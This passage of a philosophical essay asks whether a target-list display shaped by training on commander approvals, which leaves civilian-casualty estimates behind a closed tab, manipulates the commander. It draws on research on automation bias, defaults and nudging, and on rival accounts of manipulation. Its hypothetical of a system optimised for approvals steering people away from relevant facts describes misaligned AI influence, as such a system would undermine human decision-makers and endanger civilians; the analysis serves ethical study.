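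Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect*, studied undecided voters in the United States and India. The voters read about candidates through a mock search engine that ranked the same web pages in different orders, so that the top results favoured one candidate or another. Their preferences moved towards that candidate, and many of them showed no sign of noticing a bias.

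These results come from students and voters, and applying them to the commander assumes that she reads a target list much as they read a page of search results. She has an hour to read only twelve entries, which should make her less dependent on their order. But she can authorise only four strikes, so she has a reason to stop reading once she has found four good targets.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if it was the default. The effect varied a great deal, and some experiments found none. Most such experiments concern what happens to someone who does nothing, such as whether she is enrolled in a scheme. The closed tab is a different kind of default, because it affects what the commander sees but leaves her to make the choice.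 We can reasonably expect it to have some effect, but we can't assume the effect is the same size as in those experiments.

Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled several hundred results and found a modest average effect. In reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier et al., 2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and found little or no average effect. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so the published results make nudges look stronger than they are.

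The correction depends on statistical assumptions about which results go unpublished. Even if the average effect is close to zero, some nudges may have strong effects and others none, since the pooled experiments included things as different as reminders, labels and defaults. The closed tab could therefore still be harmful, but the dispute means that nobody can establish the commander's weakness just by saying that nudges are known to work.

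### Taking advice from a machine

The commander might also accept the ranking because it comes from a machine. "Automation bias" is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, "algorithm aversion", is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

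Relying on automation too much and relying on it too little have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people, and the organisation's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

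*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to advice in a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

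Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Random advice on a two-way question contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so if participants switched only when contradicted, they switched in nearly half of those cases. The estimated chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle of the range, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about something are especially prone to overconfidence.

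They argue that a sample of ordinary adults is suitable because fairly junior personnel would do this job and there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. That argument doesn't extend to the commander, who is senior, has an hour, and is choosing among twelve nominations instead of answering a yes-or-no question about one aircraft.

A later study gets somewhat closer to her. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the summary statistics, the cadets changed 14% of their answers and the civilians 23%. The paper elsewhere gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, but in both cases the cadets switched roughly 60% as often. How often the cadets switched also depended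 on how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, while the differences among the matched civilians were not statistically significant.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in machine advice was better calibrated, and suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that military education may be the reason. The cadets volunteered for the study, took part three years after the civilians, and knew more about AI. They were also more sceptical of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians clearly tended to agree.

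Cadets are future junior officers, so applying even this result to an experienced commander is a guess. Experience might teach her when to distrust the list, but it could also make her complacent, especially if the list is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

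### When following the list is sensible

It may be unfair to call any of this a weakness. Following a list with a good record is often wiser than starting from scratch, and a commander who checked everything herself would have little use for staff or software. The students who trusted Google had good reason to, because its top results are usually relevant. People also have reason to accept a default if they think someone knowledgeable chose it for them.

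The aircraft experiments show how much this matters. The civilians in the matched group got 52% of the practice attempts right, which is barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77% right. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. When it contradicts a participant who is right 52% of the time, the chance that the participant's first answer was correct is

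(0.52 × 0.30) / (0.52 × 0.30 + 0.48 × 0.70) ≈ 0.32.

He should switch. For a participant who is right 77% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.59, so she should keep her answer. In general, someone in this position should follow the more reliable source. The cadets might therefore have switched less often because they were better at recognising aircraft, even if both groups treated the advice equally sensibly.

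The earlier survey gives some reason to doubt that skill explains much of the gap. Each additional correct practice answer was associated with only about one percentage point less switching, and the cadets averaged only about one and a quarter more correct answers out of five. But five attempts are a rough measure of skill, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. These experiments also mainly measure how often people switched. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse, so the switching rate alone can't show that anyone relied on the advice too much.

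The objection is a fairly good defence of following the order of the target list. If high scores have matched good targets in the past, it is sensible for the commander to start at the top. It is a weaker defence of leaving the tab closed, because she doesn't know whether the score included civilian risk. She also can't assume that the staff have settled the matter for her, since the estimates are there for her to weigh.

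Checking also takes little time compared with what is at stake. Suppose that 95% of the nominations at the top of the list would meet her standard for civilian risk. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of her four strikes falls on a target she would have rejected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. She has an hour, and she could check all four targets by opening four tabs. Not opening them might be sensible if she had thirty seconds or four hundred nominations, but here it looks like a weakness.

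### Changing only the order

An experiment could help distinguish reliance from weakness. Researchers would give comparable commanders the same twelve nominations in different random orders, without changing the information about each one. If commanders chose a nomination more often when it was near the top, the order must have affected them.

This alone would not show a weakness, because commanders who didn't know about the shuffling could reasonably treat a high position as evidence. The search experiments have the same problem, since their participants had no reason to think that anyone had tampered with the results. So the researchers should also tell some commanders that the order is random. If the effect disappeared in that group, commanders would seem to have been using the ranking as information. If it persisted, they would be giving weight to a position they knew meant nothing.

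Varying what commanders hear about the list's record would also help. Sensible reliance should be higher when the list has been right 95% of the time than when it has been right 60% of the time. The cadets' sensitivity to how well-tested the adviser was is slight evidence that trained people adjust in this way. Another useful variation would show the scores and swap the fourth and fifth nominations when their scores differ by a thousandth of a point. A large change in approvals would be hard to justify by such a small difference.

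Researchers would need to test the tab separately, keeping the order fixed and showing half the commanders the civilian estimates on the first screen. Suppose 60 out of 100 approve the second nomination when its estimate is behind the tab, and 35 out of 100 when it is on the first screen. The placement would then have changed the decision for about 25 in every 100. Researchers could show the estimate to those who had approved without opening the tab and ask whether they wanted to reconsider. If most did, their habit of leaving tabs closed would be a weakness by their own standards.

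None of these experiments would show how the display came about. To find out whether training had exploited the weakness, investigators would have to check the training records and compare earlier versions of the display. They would look for signs that versions with the estimates behind a tab had received more approvals, and that the tab had stayed for that reason.

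## Manipulation as bypassing reason

On the vulnerability account, investigators have to know how a display came about before they can say whether it exploited the commander. They might not need to know this if manipulation depends only on what happens to her reasoning. On the bypassing-reason account, manipulation goes around or subverts a person's rational deliberation, which leaves that possibility open. The philosopher Allen Wood, who defends this account, concludes that there can be "manipulation without a manipulator".

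Raz's remark that manipulation perverts how a person reaches decisions, "forms preferences, or adopts goals" belongs to this family. On his account, the damage can happen well before any particular choice. The political theorist Alan Ware's 1981 view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is that manipulation is hidden from the person it affects, who doesn't know or doesn't understand how it works on her. Wood wrote in 2014 of influence that circumvents or subverts rational choice. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) similarly suggests that manipulation "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

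It is unclear what counts as bypassing someone's reason. An influence might leave her no room to deliberate, escape her awareness while she deliberates, or introduce something into her deliberation that isn't a reason.

### A careful commander

A more conscientious commander makes a better test than the original one, who read one screen and approved the top four, and so may seem to have hardly used her reason. Suppose the second commander spends fifty minutes on the first four nominations, reads each entry twice, questions her analysts about the identifications and compares the military value of the targets. She never reads past the fourth entry or opens the tabs, so she has thought hard about only one of the 495 ways to choose four targets from twelve.

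If bypassing reason means that no deliberation takes place, her reason has not been bypassed. The clearest examples of such bypassing come from fiction or popular myth. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as people imagine, with a hidden message making viewers buy a drink they had never considered. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) mentions two examples invented by philosophers: a man who can control another's choices by controlling his brain, and a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash a lazy academic into working harder.

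This reading excludes almost everything people ordinarily call manipulation. Gorin describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The trick works only because the voters reason about what they hear. They take the quotations as evidence that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

The second reading, on which the person is unaware of the influence, fits the commander better, although it depends on what she has to be unaware of. She can see the order and the tabs, but not how much they affect her decision. Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a kind of manipulation that works only because the person is unaware of the chain of events that changes her behaviour. The closed tabs probably meet this test, because the commander would open them if someone told her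 that hiding the civilian estimates leads people to approve targets they would otherwise reject. The order of the list is a harder case, since she might still favour the top entries after a warning.

One problem with requiring a lack of awareness is that nagging and peer pressure are easy to notice. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intentions have to be covert, even if the influence is not. But a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his intentions plain. The reply also doesn't help with the learned list, because nobody there had an intention that could be hidden.

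A second problem is that people rarely understand how things influence them. The commander may trust a calm analyst more than a nervous one without realising it, but it would be odd to say the analyst manipulates her just by being calm. If manipulation required only that she not understand the influence, most of what happens in a headquarters would count as manipulation.

Her situation best fits the remaining reading, on which something other than a reason enters her deliberation. Choosing four targets involves deciding which nominations to consider and then which of those to strike. Her reasoning in the second stage could be excellent, but she never reasoned about the first, because the list determined which nominations she considered. The position of the tab also kept the civilian estimates out of her comparison, and a tab's position is not a reason for or against a strike. She could spend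 another hour improving her reasoning about the top four without correcting either problem.

This reading is still too broad. A road-safety film that shows a crash in detail may tell drivers nothing new about texting while driving, but it isn't obviously manipulative. Neither is asking someone to imagine being the person her plan would affect. A photograph of the apartment block beside the second target would add no information to an estimate that already counted the residents, but it might help the commander give that number the weight it deserves.

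One reply to these examples is that appeals to emotion can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves open which appeals to emotion are manipulative, the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

The most promising repair is to count only influences that make deliberation worse. The photograph helps the commander respond to her reasons, while the closed tab hinders her. This is close to Hanna's version of the trickery account, but it doesn't require anyone to use the influence intentionally. On this reading, all three lists subvert the commander's reason equally.

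### Wood's case for a broad concept

Wood accepts the consequence that manipulation doesn't require a manipulator. One of his examples is the market, where buyers and sellers respond to prices and to each other, and the combined result can distort people's choices even though none of them planned it. This might happen in a price bubble. Someone buys shares because the price has been rising, and her purchase pushes up the price the next buyer sees. Thousands of people can end up making decisions they would reject on calmer reflection, even if nobody lied or spread rumours.

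His other example is advertising, considered as an institution. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire", and compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Each advertiser wants to sell a particular product, but thousands of advertisements together might teach people to look to shopping for things it can't give them, such as friendship or self-respect. No advertiser needs to have intended that, and many might regret it.

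Wood's later *Propaganda and Democracy* (2016) takes a similar view of public communication, treating advertising and much public discourse as examples of communication that aims "to manipulate rather than to reason". An institution might have that general character even if some of the people in it are sincere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Phillips, who assembled a large body of evidence in 1997 to argue that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. If he is right, advertising is a weaker example than Wood needs, but that wouldn't refute the general claim.

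Wood uses such a broad concept because circumstances can limit rational choice just as a person can. This is easiest to see with coercion. Suppose one farmer sells his land cheaply because a gangster threatens to burn his crops, and another does so because a drought has killed his. Neither has an acceptable alternative. The first farmer has someone to blame, but both have lost the same freedom to decide what to do with their land. Someone who values that freedom has reason to fear losing it in either way.

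The same argument seems to apply to manipulation. The commander wants to choose targets based on the relevant facts, including how many civilians are nearby. The closed tab prevents her from doing so in all three histories. Whether an engineer planned the closed tab makes little difference to her, and certainly to the people living near the second target.

Wood offers a reply to the objection that "manipulation" is an accusation and therefore requires someone to accuse. He thinks words like "manipulation" and "coercion" are more useful if their definitions, unlike that of "murder", don't include wrongness. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says they can then refer to the "objective facts" that give us reasons to condemn or approve something. On this approach, we first establish that something subverted the commander's choice, and then ask whether anyone did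 wrong.

The word "poisoning" works this way. A murderer can poison someone's soup, and so can a mushroom the cook mistook for an edible one. A doctor makes the same diagnosis and gives the same treatment in both cases, though the cook's intentions matter to the police. If manipulation is similarly a kind of damage to someone's decision, it is reasonable to identify the damage before looking for a culprit.

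Wood's view also has a practical advantage. If manipulation depends only on the effect, investigators could detect it with an experiment that varies the position of the civilian estimates, without needing the engineer's emails or the training records.

### Baron's reply about advertisers

Marcia Baron replies that it is advertisers, not advertising, who manipulate people. This is convincing for a single advertisement. Somebody decided to associate cigarettes with a rugged cowboy, and it would be strange to blame the institution while overlooking the people who ran the campaign. Talking about institutions can also make it too easy for their members to avoid responsibility.

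The reply is less convincing for effects that no advertiser intended. If thousands of campaigns jointly make people dissatisfied with their lives, each advertiser might have manipulated customers into buying one product without having manipulated anyone into general dissatisfaction. On Noggle's account, an advertiser who believes his own advertisement isn't acting manipulatively, so a whole industry of such people could in principle contain no manipulators. Baron herself thinks recklessness about one's methods can be enough for manipulation, so she could still hold many of them responsible.

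The market example has no equivalent of the advertisers. In a price bubble, the buyers who mislead others by pushing up the price are also misled by it. Baron could reasonably deny that bubbles manipulate anyone, but pointing to the advertisers doesn't establish that they don't.

For the learned list, her reply would point to the developers, who rewarded the system for approvals much as an advertising agency rewards its staff for sales. But the agency's staff know that they are trying to influence customers, and usually have some idea how, while the developers didn't know that the tab influenced anyone. The developers may well deserve blame for the display, but Baron's point about advertisers doesn't show that they are the real manipulators.

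### The streak of mud

A more serious objection to Wood is that his view counts too much as manipulation. Pepp and co-authors give the example of a superstitious woman who mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and acts on her superstition about cracks. The mud has interfered with her rational choice, since she has a false belief about what is in front of her and responds to it unreasonably. But hardly anyone would say that the mud manipulated her.

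Blaming the woman's superstition would not help Wood's defender. Manipulators often rely on faults that people already have, and someone who painted a fake crack to frighten her would be manipulating her even though the superstition was hers. The painted crack and the mud could look identical and have the same effect. The natural explanation for judging them differently is that the painter put the crack there to affect her, while the mud just landed there.

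The leftover list resembles the mud. The commander usually leaves tabs closed, and the old template happens to put something important behind one. Similarly, the woman is superstitious about cracks, and the mud happens to look like one. If the mud doesn't manipulate her, it is hard to see why the template would manipulate the commander.

Unlike mud, the template was made by people for others to read, and the commander has a right to expect a military display to show her what she needs. This makes the leftover list a worse failure of design, but it doesn't make it manipulation. If a badly printed map sent a patrol into a minefield, the patrol's families would have a strong complaint against the printers, but it would be wrong to call the misprint manipulation.

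The definition in *Defining Manipulation* has a related difficulty. Taken literally, it covers mud, because mud doesn't respect anybody's capacity for choice. But normally only an agent can fail to respect someone. If the definition means that, it excludes the mud and the leftover list. It also excludes the learned list, unless the developers count as having failed to respect the commander.

A defender of Wood could accept that the mud manipulates the woman. People once thought it odd to call a whale a mammal, and a useful theory can change how people apply a word. Someone can also be poisoned without a poisoner. The defender might say that people hesitate to say the mud manipulates her only because they usually talk about manipulation when they want to blame someone.

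This makes the concept much less informative. A commander can misjudge a target because of fog, a smudge on a lens or a coincidence in the date of a report. If all of these manipulate her, saying that the target list manipulated her doesn't distinguish it from any other source of error. An armed force that wants fewer mistakes might not mind, since it should fix smudged lenses as well as bad displays, but it also has reason to treat them differently. A smudge is as likely to hide a weapons store as a school, while an engineer who wants approvals will hide whatever discourages them, and may do so again after someone moves the tab.

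Wood also doesn't need to count the mud as manipulation to keep his own examples, the market and the advertising industry. Advertisers tend to keep campaigns that sell and drop those that don't, so the advertisements people see are there partly because of how people responded to earlier ones. The mud, by contrast, would have been there whatever the woman believed about cracks. Wood could therefore include advertising and exclude the mud by adding a condition about why the influence is there, roughly as Pepp and co-authors do with their selection condition. The learned list would then be a better candidate for manipulation than the leftover list. But the commander's reasoning is the same in both cases, so bypassing reason would no longer be enough to make an influence manipulative.

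### Good reasons as tools

So far the objection has been that an influence can bypass or subvert reason without being manipulation. Gorin argues that someone can also manipulate another person while giving her only good reasons.

Gorin reaches this conclusion by testing several accounts of what it means to subvert someone's rational capacities. One is that the manipulator actively interferes with them, as when officials frighten the public so that people won't look closely at a security bill. His counterexample uses the framing effect. A ninety-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. To avoid a quarrel, he tells her truthfully that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. The doctor has manipulated her, but he didn't create the bias he used.

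A better idea is that manipulation prevents a person's rational capacities from serving their function, which is to help her achieve her own ends. The patient wants every chance of better health, and the wording leads her to turn one down. This idea also fits the closed tab, which stops the commander from applying her own standard for civilian risk. It would apply to the old template as well, because it depends on how the influence affects a person's capacities and not on where the obstacle came from.

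Gorin finds counterexamples to this too. A framing effect can help a severely depressed patient choose in line with her considered judgement when her depression would otherwise have prevented it. He also imagines a man, Jacques, who believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the best arguments for atheism, hoping that he will kill himself, and Jacques does. James relies on Jacques's reasoning without distorting it.

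One might answer that Jacques's suicide was unreasonable whatever he believed, and that rational capacities are supposed to lead people to what they really have reason to do. Gorin responds with a case in which they do. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and he spends the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust. Then he has to leave the country, so he never tells the lie. You had good reason to trust him, and his advice served you well, but if you later read about the plot in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along.

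A target list could work in much the same way. Suppose the engineer shows a civilian estimate on the first screen whenever it is low, because low numbers reassure commanders, and puts it behind a tab whenever it is high. The estimate for the first nomination is low, so the commander sees an accurate and relevant figure, and she is right to approve the strike. But the engineer showed her the figure only because it would get her approval. He still seems to be manipulating her, even though she has responded well to a good reason.

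A defender of the bypassing-reason account could reply that the manipulation lies in the overall plan, which threatens her reasoning, and not in each honest figure. That reply works fairly well in the engineer's case, since the missing estimates will mislead her elsewhere on the list. It works less well in the case of the liar who leaves the country, because his plan never damages anyone's reasoning.

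That example depends heavily on the plan in the journal, however. Without it, the adviser would just have given two months of good advice. The advice seems manipulative because of what the adviser was trying to do. So although Gorin's case is a good reason to doubt that manipulation must bypass reason, it doesn't help to show that a process without a mind can manipulate.

Gorin's later definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, makes this explicit by describing manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it would change when the reasons changed. The learned list fails to track them, because the first screen would look the same if the civilian estimate for the second nomination rose from three people to thirty. But nobody deliberately made it that way, so on Gorin's definition it isn't manipulation.

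### Reason turned against itself

Massimo Renzo also starts from the observation that manipulators often need their victims to think. In work from 2025 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, he argues that manipulation uses a person's practical agency (her ability to act on what she takes to be her reasons) to undermine her efforts to respond to the reasons she actually has. She may fail to do what she has reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason.

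This describes the careful commander better than saying that her reason is bypassed. The tuned list works because she thinks about the four nominations, compares them, concludes that the second is worth a strike and signs the order with confidence. An engineer who wanted approvals would welcome such a commander, because she could defend the decision afterwards. Renzo's second possibility applies to the other strikes. If the third nomination is a good target but she approves it mainly because it is third, she does the right thing for the wrong reason.

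In 2005, the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that manipulation typically relies on the victim making her own choice, and therefore doesn't take away her autonomy. Renzo agrees that the victim still chooses, but he thinks this is what makes manipulation objectionable, because the manipulator makes her ability to choose serve his purposes. Kant held that it is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, and on Renzo's view the manipulator uses the capacity that makes her a person. He also objects to manipulation for someone's own good, because the manipulator still imposes an end on her instead of letting her decide which ends to pursue and how.

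All views of this kind need to specify which reasons they are about, and this is difficult. The commander has moral reasons to protect civilians, military reasons to hit valuable targets and perhaps selfish reasons to please superiors who want quick approvals. The closed tab interferes with some of these more than others. In this case, the most relevant reasons are those that bear on selecting targets within her own standard for civilian risk. This choice suits a commander with such a standard, but it isn't a general answer.

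Renzo's view also brings back intention, since he defines a manipulator as someone who *intentionally* exploits another person's agency *in order to* undermine her response to reasons. His explanation of what is wrong with manipulation depends on this requirement, because using someone as a means involves having an end that she is a means to. The engineer's end is to get certain targets approved, and the commander's reasoning is part of his plan for achieving it.

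The training that produced the learned list optimized a measure but had no ends of its own. The developers did have an end, and in a sense they used commanders' decisions to achieve it, since they trained the system on approvals. But they didn't intend to make commanders respond badly to their own reasons, so the learned list isn't manipulation by Renzo's definition, just as it wasn't by Noggle's.

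Without the requirement of intention, Renzo's definition would count as manipulation any influence that works through a person's own reasoning and makes her respond badly to her reasons. The learned list would then qualify, but so would the leftover list. The mud would too, because the superstitious woman reasons from what she sees to what she does.

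## Carelessness instead of intention

If manipulation requires an intention to make someone reason badly, the learned list isn't manipulative, and if it requires nothing of its source, even a streak of mud can manipulate people. Some philosophers have looked for a requirement between these two. People who want something from others often use whatever works, without planning to mislead anyone or thinking much about why it works. If such carelessness is enough for manipulation, the developers of the learned list may be manipulators.

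### An aim without a plan to mislead

Marcia Baron thinks that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something, but doesn't have to aim to mislead them. Being reckless about the means is enough. In criminal law, recklessness usually involves knowingly taking a serious risk. Suppose a staff officer wants the commander's signature before lunch. He tells her that the weather is turning and that another headquarters has already approved its list, without having checked either claim. He isn't trying to mislead her, but he knows that he might be, and he carries on because it seems to be working.

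This is consistent with Baron's example of the odd apology. The officer knew he was after a signature, so he couldn't honestly claim to have had no idea what he was doing. He could truthfully say that he never meant to mislead the commander, but that would be a poor excuse.

In a 2003 paper, Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying to influence others too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as letting a drunk guest drive home without trying to stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this view and objects that someone can go too far without manipulating anyone, for instance by offering rational arguments to a person who has made it clear that they don't want to hear them. Recklessness about means is a more useful criterion here, since offering a sound argument isn't reckless, even when it is unwelcome.

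The philosopher Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who sends lavish gifts to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously want them to feel guilty, but the gifts still seem manipulative.

Whether Joan's gifts are manipulative depends on why she sends them. If she is just as generous to friends who visit her every week, the guilt may be a side effect of her generosity, and her relatives may deserve to feel it. If the gifts become more lavish after every missed visit, it is more plausible that she wants something from her relatives and hasn't admitted it to herself. In that case she has an aim she isn't aware of. So the example is good evidence that manipulators don't need a conscious intention, but weaker evidence that they need no aim at all. Unlike Joan, the procedure that trained the learned list has no mind in which an unacknowledged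 wish could exist.

### What the manipulator doesn't care about

Michael Klenk's *indifference view* also combines an aim with a kind of carelessness. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it is aimed at some effect on a person and the influencer's choice of means is not explained by the aim of showing that person reasons.

One of Klenk's examples is a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement. The effect he wants is votes, and he chose the picture because it would stir up xenophobia, not because it would show anyone a reason to vote for him. He may not particularly want voters to reason badly. If they had responded better to a table of tax rates, he might have printed that instead, and on Klenk's view he would still have been manipulating them.

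The view depends on what it means to reveal reasons. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a means of influence reveals reasons if it makes someone more likely to act as her reasons support *because* she recognises those reasons. It doesn't have to be an argument. The photograph of the apartment block beside the second target would count if it helped the commander recognise a reason.

Someone can care whether a person has good reasons to do something without caring whether she sees them. Parents usually know that a child has good reasons to go to bed, but they may use whatever gets her there. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation and suspects that it is often permissible. He also accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative, because sellers often don't aim to show buyers their reasons. On such a broad account, calling something manipulation is not much of an accusation, and showing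 that it is wrong requires a separate argument.

Klenk favours a narrow reading of his view, on which only the influencer's motives count. Trying and failing to show someone her reasons is therefore not manipulation, but pursuing a different end is, even if the influencer happens to show her good reasons along the way. This explains why the engineer who displays only the reassuring civilian estimates manipulates the commander, even though each figure is accurate.

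Klenk originally called the view "carelessness". Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word suggested laziness, whereas manipulators are often meticulous. Iago plans every detail of Othello's downfall, but he doesn't care whether Othello sees any real reason for his own actions.

A rough test is to ask whether the influencer would have chosen the same means even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk tries this on the meditation app Headspace, which sends its users reminders to be mindful. If the designers wanted only to increase use of the app, they would have sent the reminders anyway, so the answer is yes and the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's 2021 paper actually says that the answer "no" shows manipulation, but this seems to be a slip, because it contradicts his own definition.)

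The test fails when revealing reasons is the only method that works. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes an attempt to influence the relentlessly logical Mr Spock through written proofs. A schemer would have to choose proofs that reveal reasons, so he would pass the test even if he cared only about getting his way. The draft adds the condition that whatever method the influencer chose would have revealed reasons, but the schemer meets that condition too. Klenk's later papers use a better test, which is what explains the influencer's choice, and the schemer chose proofs because they work on Spock.

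### Cases the other accounts miss

*Interpersonal Manipulation* supports the indifference view with counterexamples to the trickery account. In one, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. In another, Taylor hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a hard-drinking fraternity. Neither case seems to involve an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Noggle's later Mistake Account can explain such pressure if the victims act against their own judgement. But Carola may sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than letting Mark hurt himself.

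Taylor's case is less convincing. In the draft, nobody in the fraternity is trying to make him drink, and he may have worked out for himself what it takes to fit in. Unless someone has an aim, this is not manipulation on Klenk's view either.

The draft also describes two politicians who use people's proper responses for their own ends. One makes sexist remarks so that his opponents will react angrily and put off undecided voters. The other gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it and only wants to win. The anger is appropriate and the arguments are sound, so neither politician is trying to make people fall short of an ideal.

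The second politician is a difficult example for everyone. Her voters have learned something true and can hold her to her promises. If she manipulates them, then a barrister who argues well for a client she privately dislikes also seems to be manipulating people. Klenk can reply that such manipulation may be harmless, but many people would probably say it isn't manipulation.

His best counterexample is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. On the trickery account, the manager would be manipulating the pupils only if he wanted them to choose badly, or at least for bad reasons. But he just wants them to eat more salad, and if their reasoning suffers, that is a side effect. The developers of the learned list are in a similar position, since the commander's neglect of the civilian estimates was a side effect of pursuing approvals.

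Klenk's first objection to the vulnerability account is that exploiting weaknesses is a means manipulators often use, not a criterion for manipulation. Police officers sometimes use violence, for example, but we don't identify police work by whether it involves violence. A manager can exploit an employee's dependence on her job by openly threatening her career, and Susser and colleagues wouldn't call that manipulation because nothing about it is hidden.

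Klenk also rejects the requirement that the influence be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, the advertisements would not count as manipulation because she understands them. Klenk thinks the requirement wrongly places the burden on victims, because it encourages governments to educate them instead of restraining manipulators. An armed force could make the same mistake by training commanders to search through tabs without changing the display.

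These arguments work better against the hidden-influence requirement than against an exploitation requirement. Zaire's advertisers may well be exploiting a weakness, and Klenk's examples still allow an account in which the tab exploits the commander's habits the way an orchid exploits a bee.

The indifference view does draw attention to something the vulnerability account can miss. Klenk discusses the researcher Wang's argument about FICO, the credit score that most American lenders use. Wang worries that publishing how the score works leads people to treat its standards as natural and stop questioning them, which benefits lenders. Klenk doubts that this exploits a vulnerability, but he thinks disclosure can still be manipulative if a company publishes information only to satisfy a regulator or make a good impression. The civilian estimates might be on the system for a similar reason. If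 the contract required them to be "available to the user", putting them in a tab that nobody opens would meet the requirement.

### An aim that nobody has

To cover software as well as people, Klenk interprets "aimed" in terms of function. An influence is aimed at an effect if it occurs because it has the function of producing that effect. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of YouTube's recommender system, which optimises for engagement. The system steers people towards more viewing, and this is not accidental even if nobody intended a particular person to watch a particular video.

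Some websites make a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel, and Klenk says the function of this design is to lock customers in. It can have that function even if the person who built the cancellation page was only copying a common layout. Klenk also points out that when executives do have intentions, those intentions may be only weakly connected to the effect on any one user.

On this reading, the learned list is manipulation. The training procedure had the function of increasing approvals, which explains the closed tab. Revealing reasons played no part in the explanation, because the procedure rewarded only approvals. The leftover list is not manipulation, because its tabs were not there to affect anyone's decisions. Klenk's view can therefore distinguish the two lists, unlike Barnhill's definition and Wood's broad concept.

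But the functional reading may count too much software as manipulative, a risk Klenk acknowledges for generative AI. In 2021 he suggested that something might in principle prevent machines from influencing people without manipulating them, since most machines couldn't comprehend causes, let alone reasons. That premise is harder to defend now that chatbots routinely discuss both, although philosophers can still dispute whether chatbots understand them.

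The aim of revealing reasons can explain what a system displays even if the system doesn't understand those reasons. Suppose developers compare two designs. When the estimates of nearby civilians are behind a tab, 60 of 100 commanders approve the second nomination, but only 30 can say how many civilians are likely to be nearby. When the estimates are on the opening screen, 35 approve it and 90 can give the number. Rewarding approvals would select the tab, while rewarding commanders' knowledge of the number would select the opening screen, even though the software understands no more about civilians than before. Knowing a number is only a rough measure of seeing a reason, and training could produce tricks that raise that score too. But unlike the learned list, the display would no longer be indifferent to whether commanders see the reasons.

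### What the designers knew

The developers of the learned list noticed nothing. Three versions of their story give different results, depending on whether the developers noticed anything and, if they didn't, why not.

In one version of the case, the developers never tested the display on anyone. They assumed that commanders would open every tab, and they would have been horrified to learn otherwise. Baron's account may not apply to them, because recklessness in the legal sense involves awareness of a risk, and they were only negligent. Klenk's view still applies, however conscientious the developers were, because it depends on why the display took this form, and it wasn't designed this way to show commanders the reasons relevant to their decisions.

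In another version, a tester warned the developers that reviewers skip the second tab, where the estimates are. The developers released the system anyway because they were behind schedule. That was reckless, and both Baron and Klenk can call them manipulators. They still differ from the engineer behind the tuned list, who *wanted* reviewers to skip the tab. But if they kept the tab because the warning made them expect more approvals, they no longer differ from the engineer in this way.

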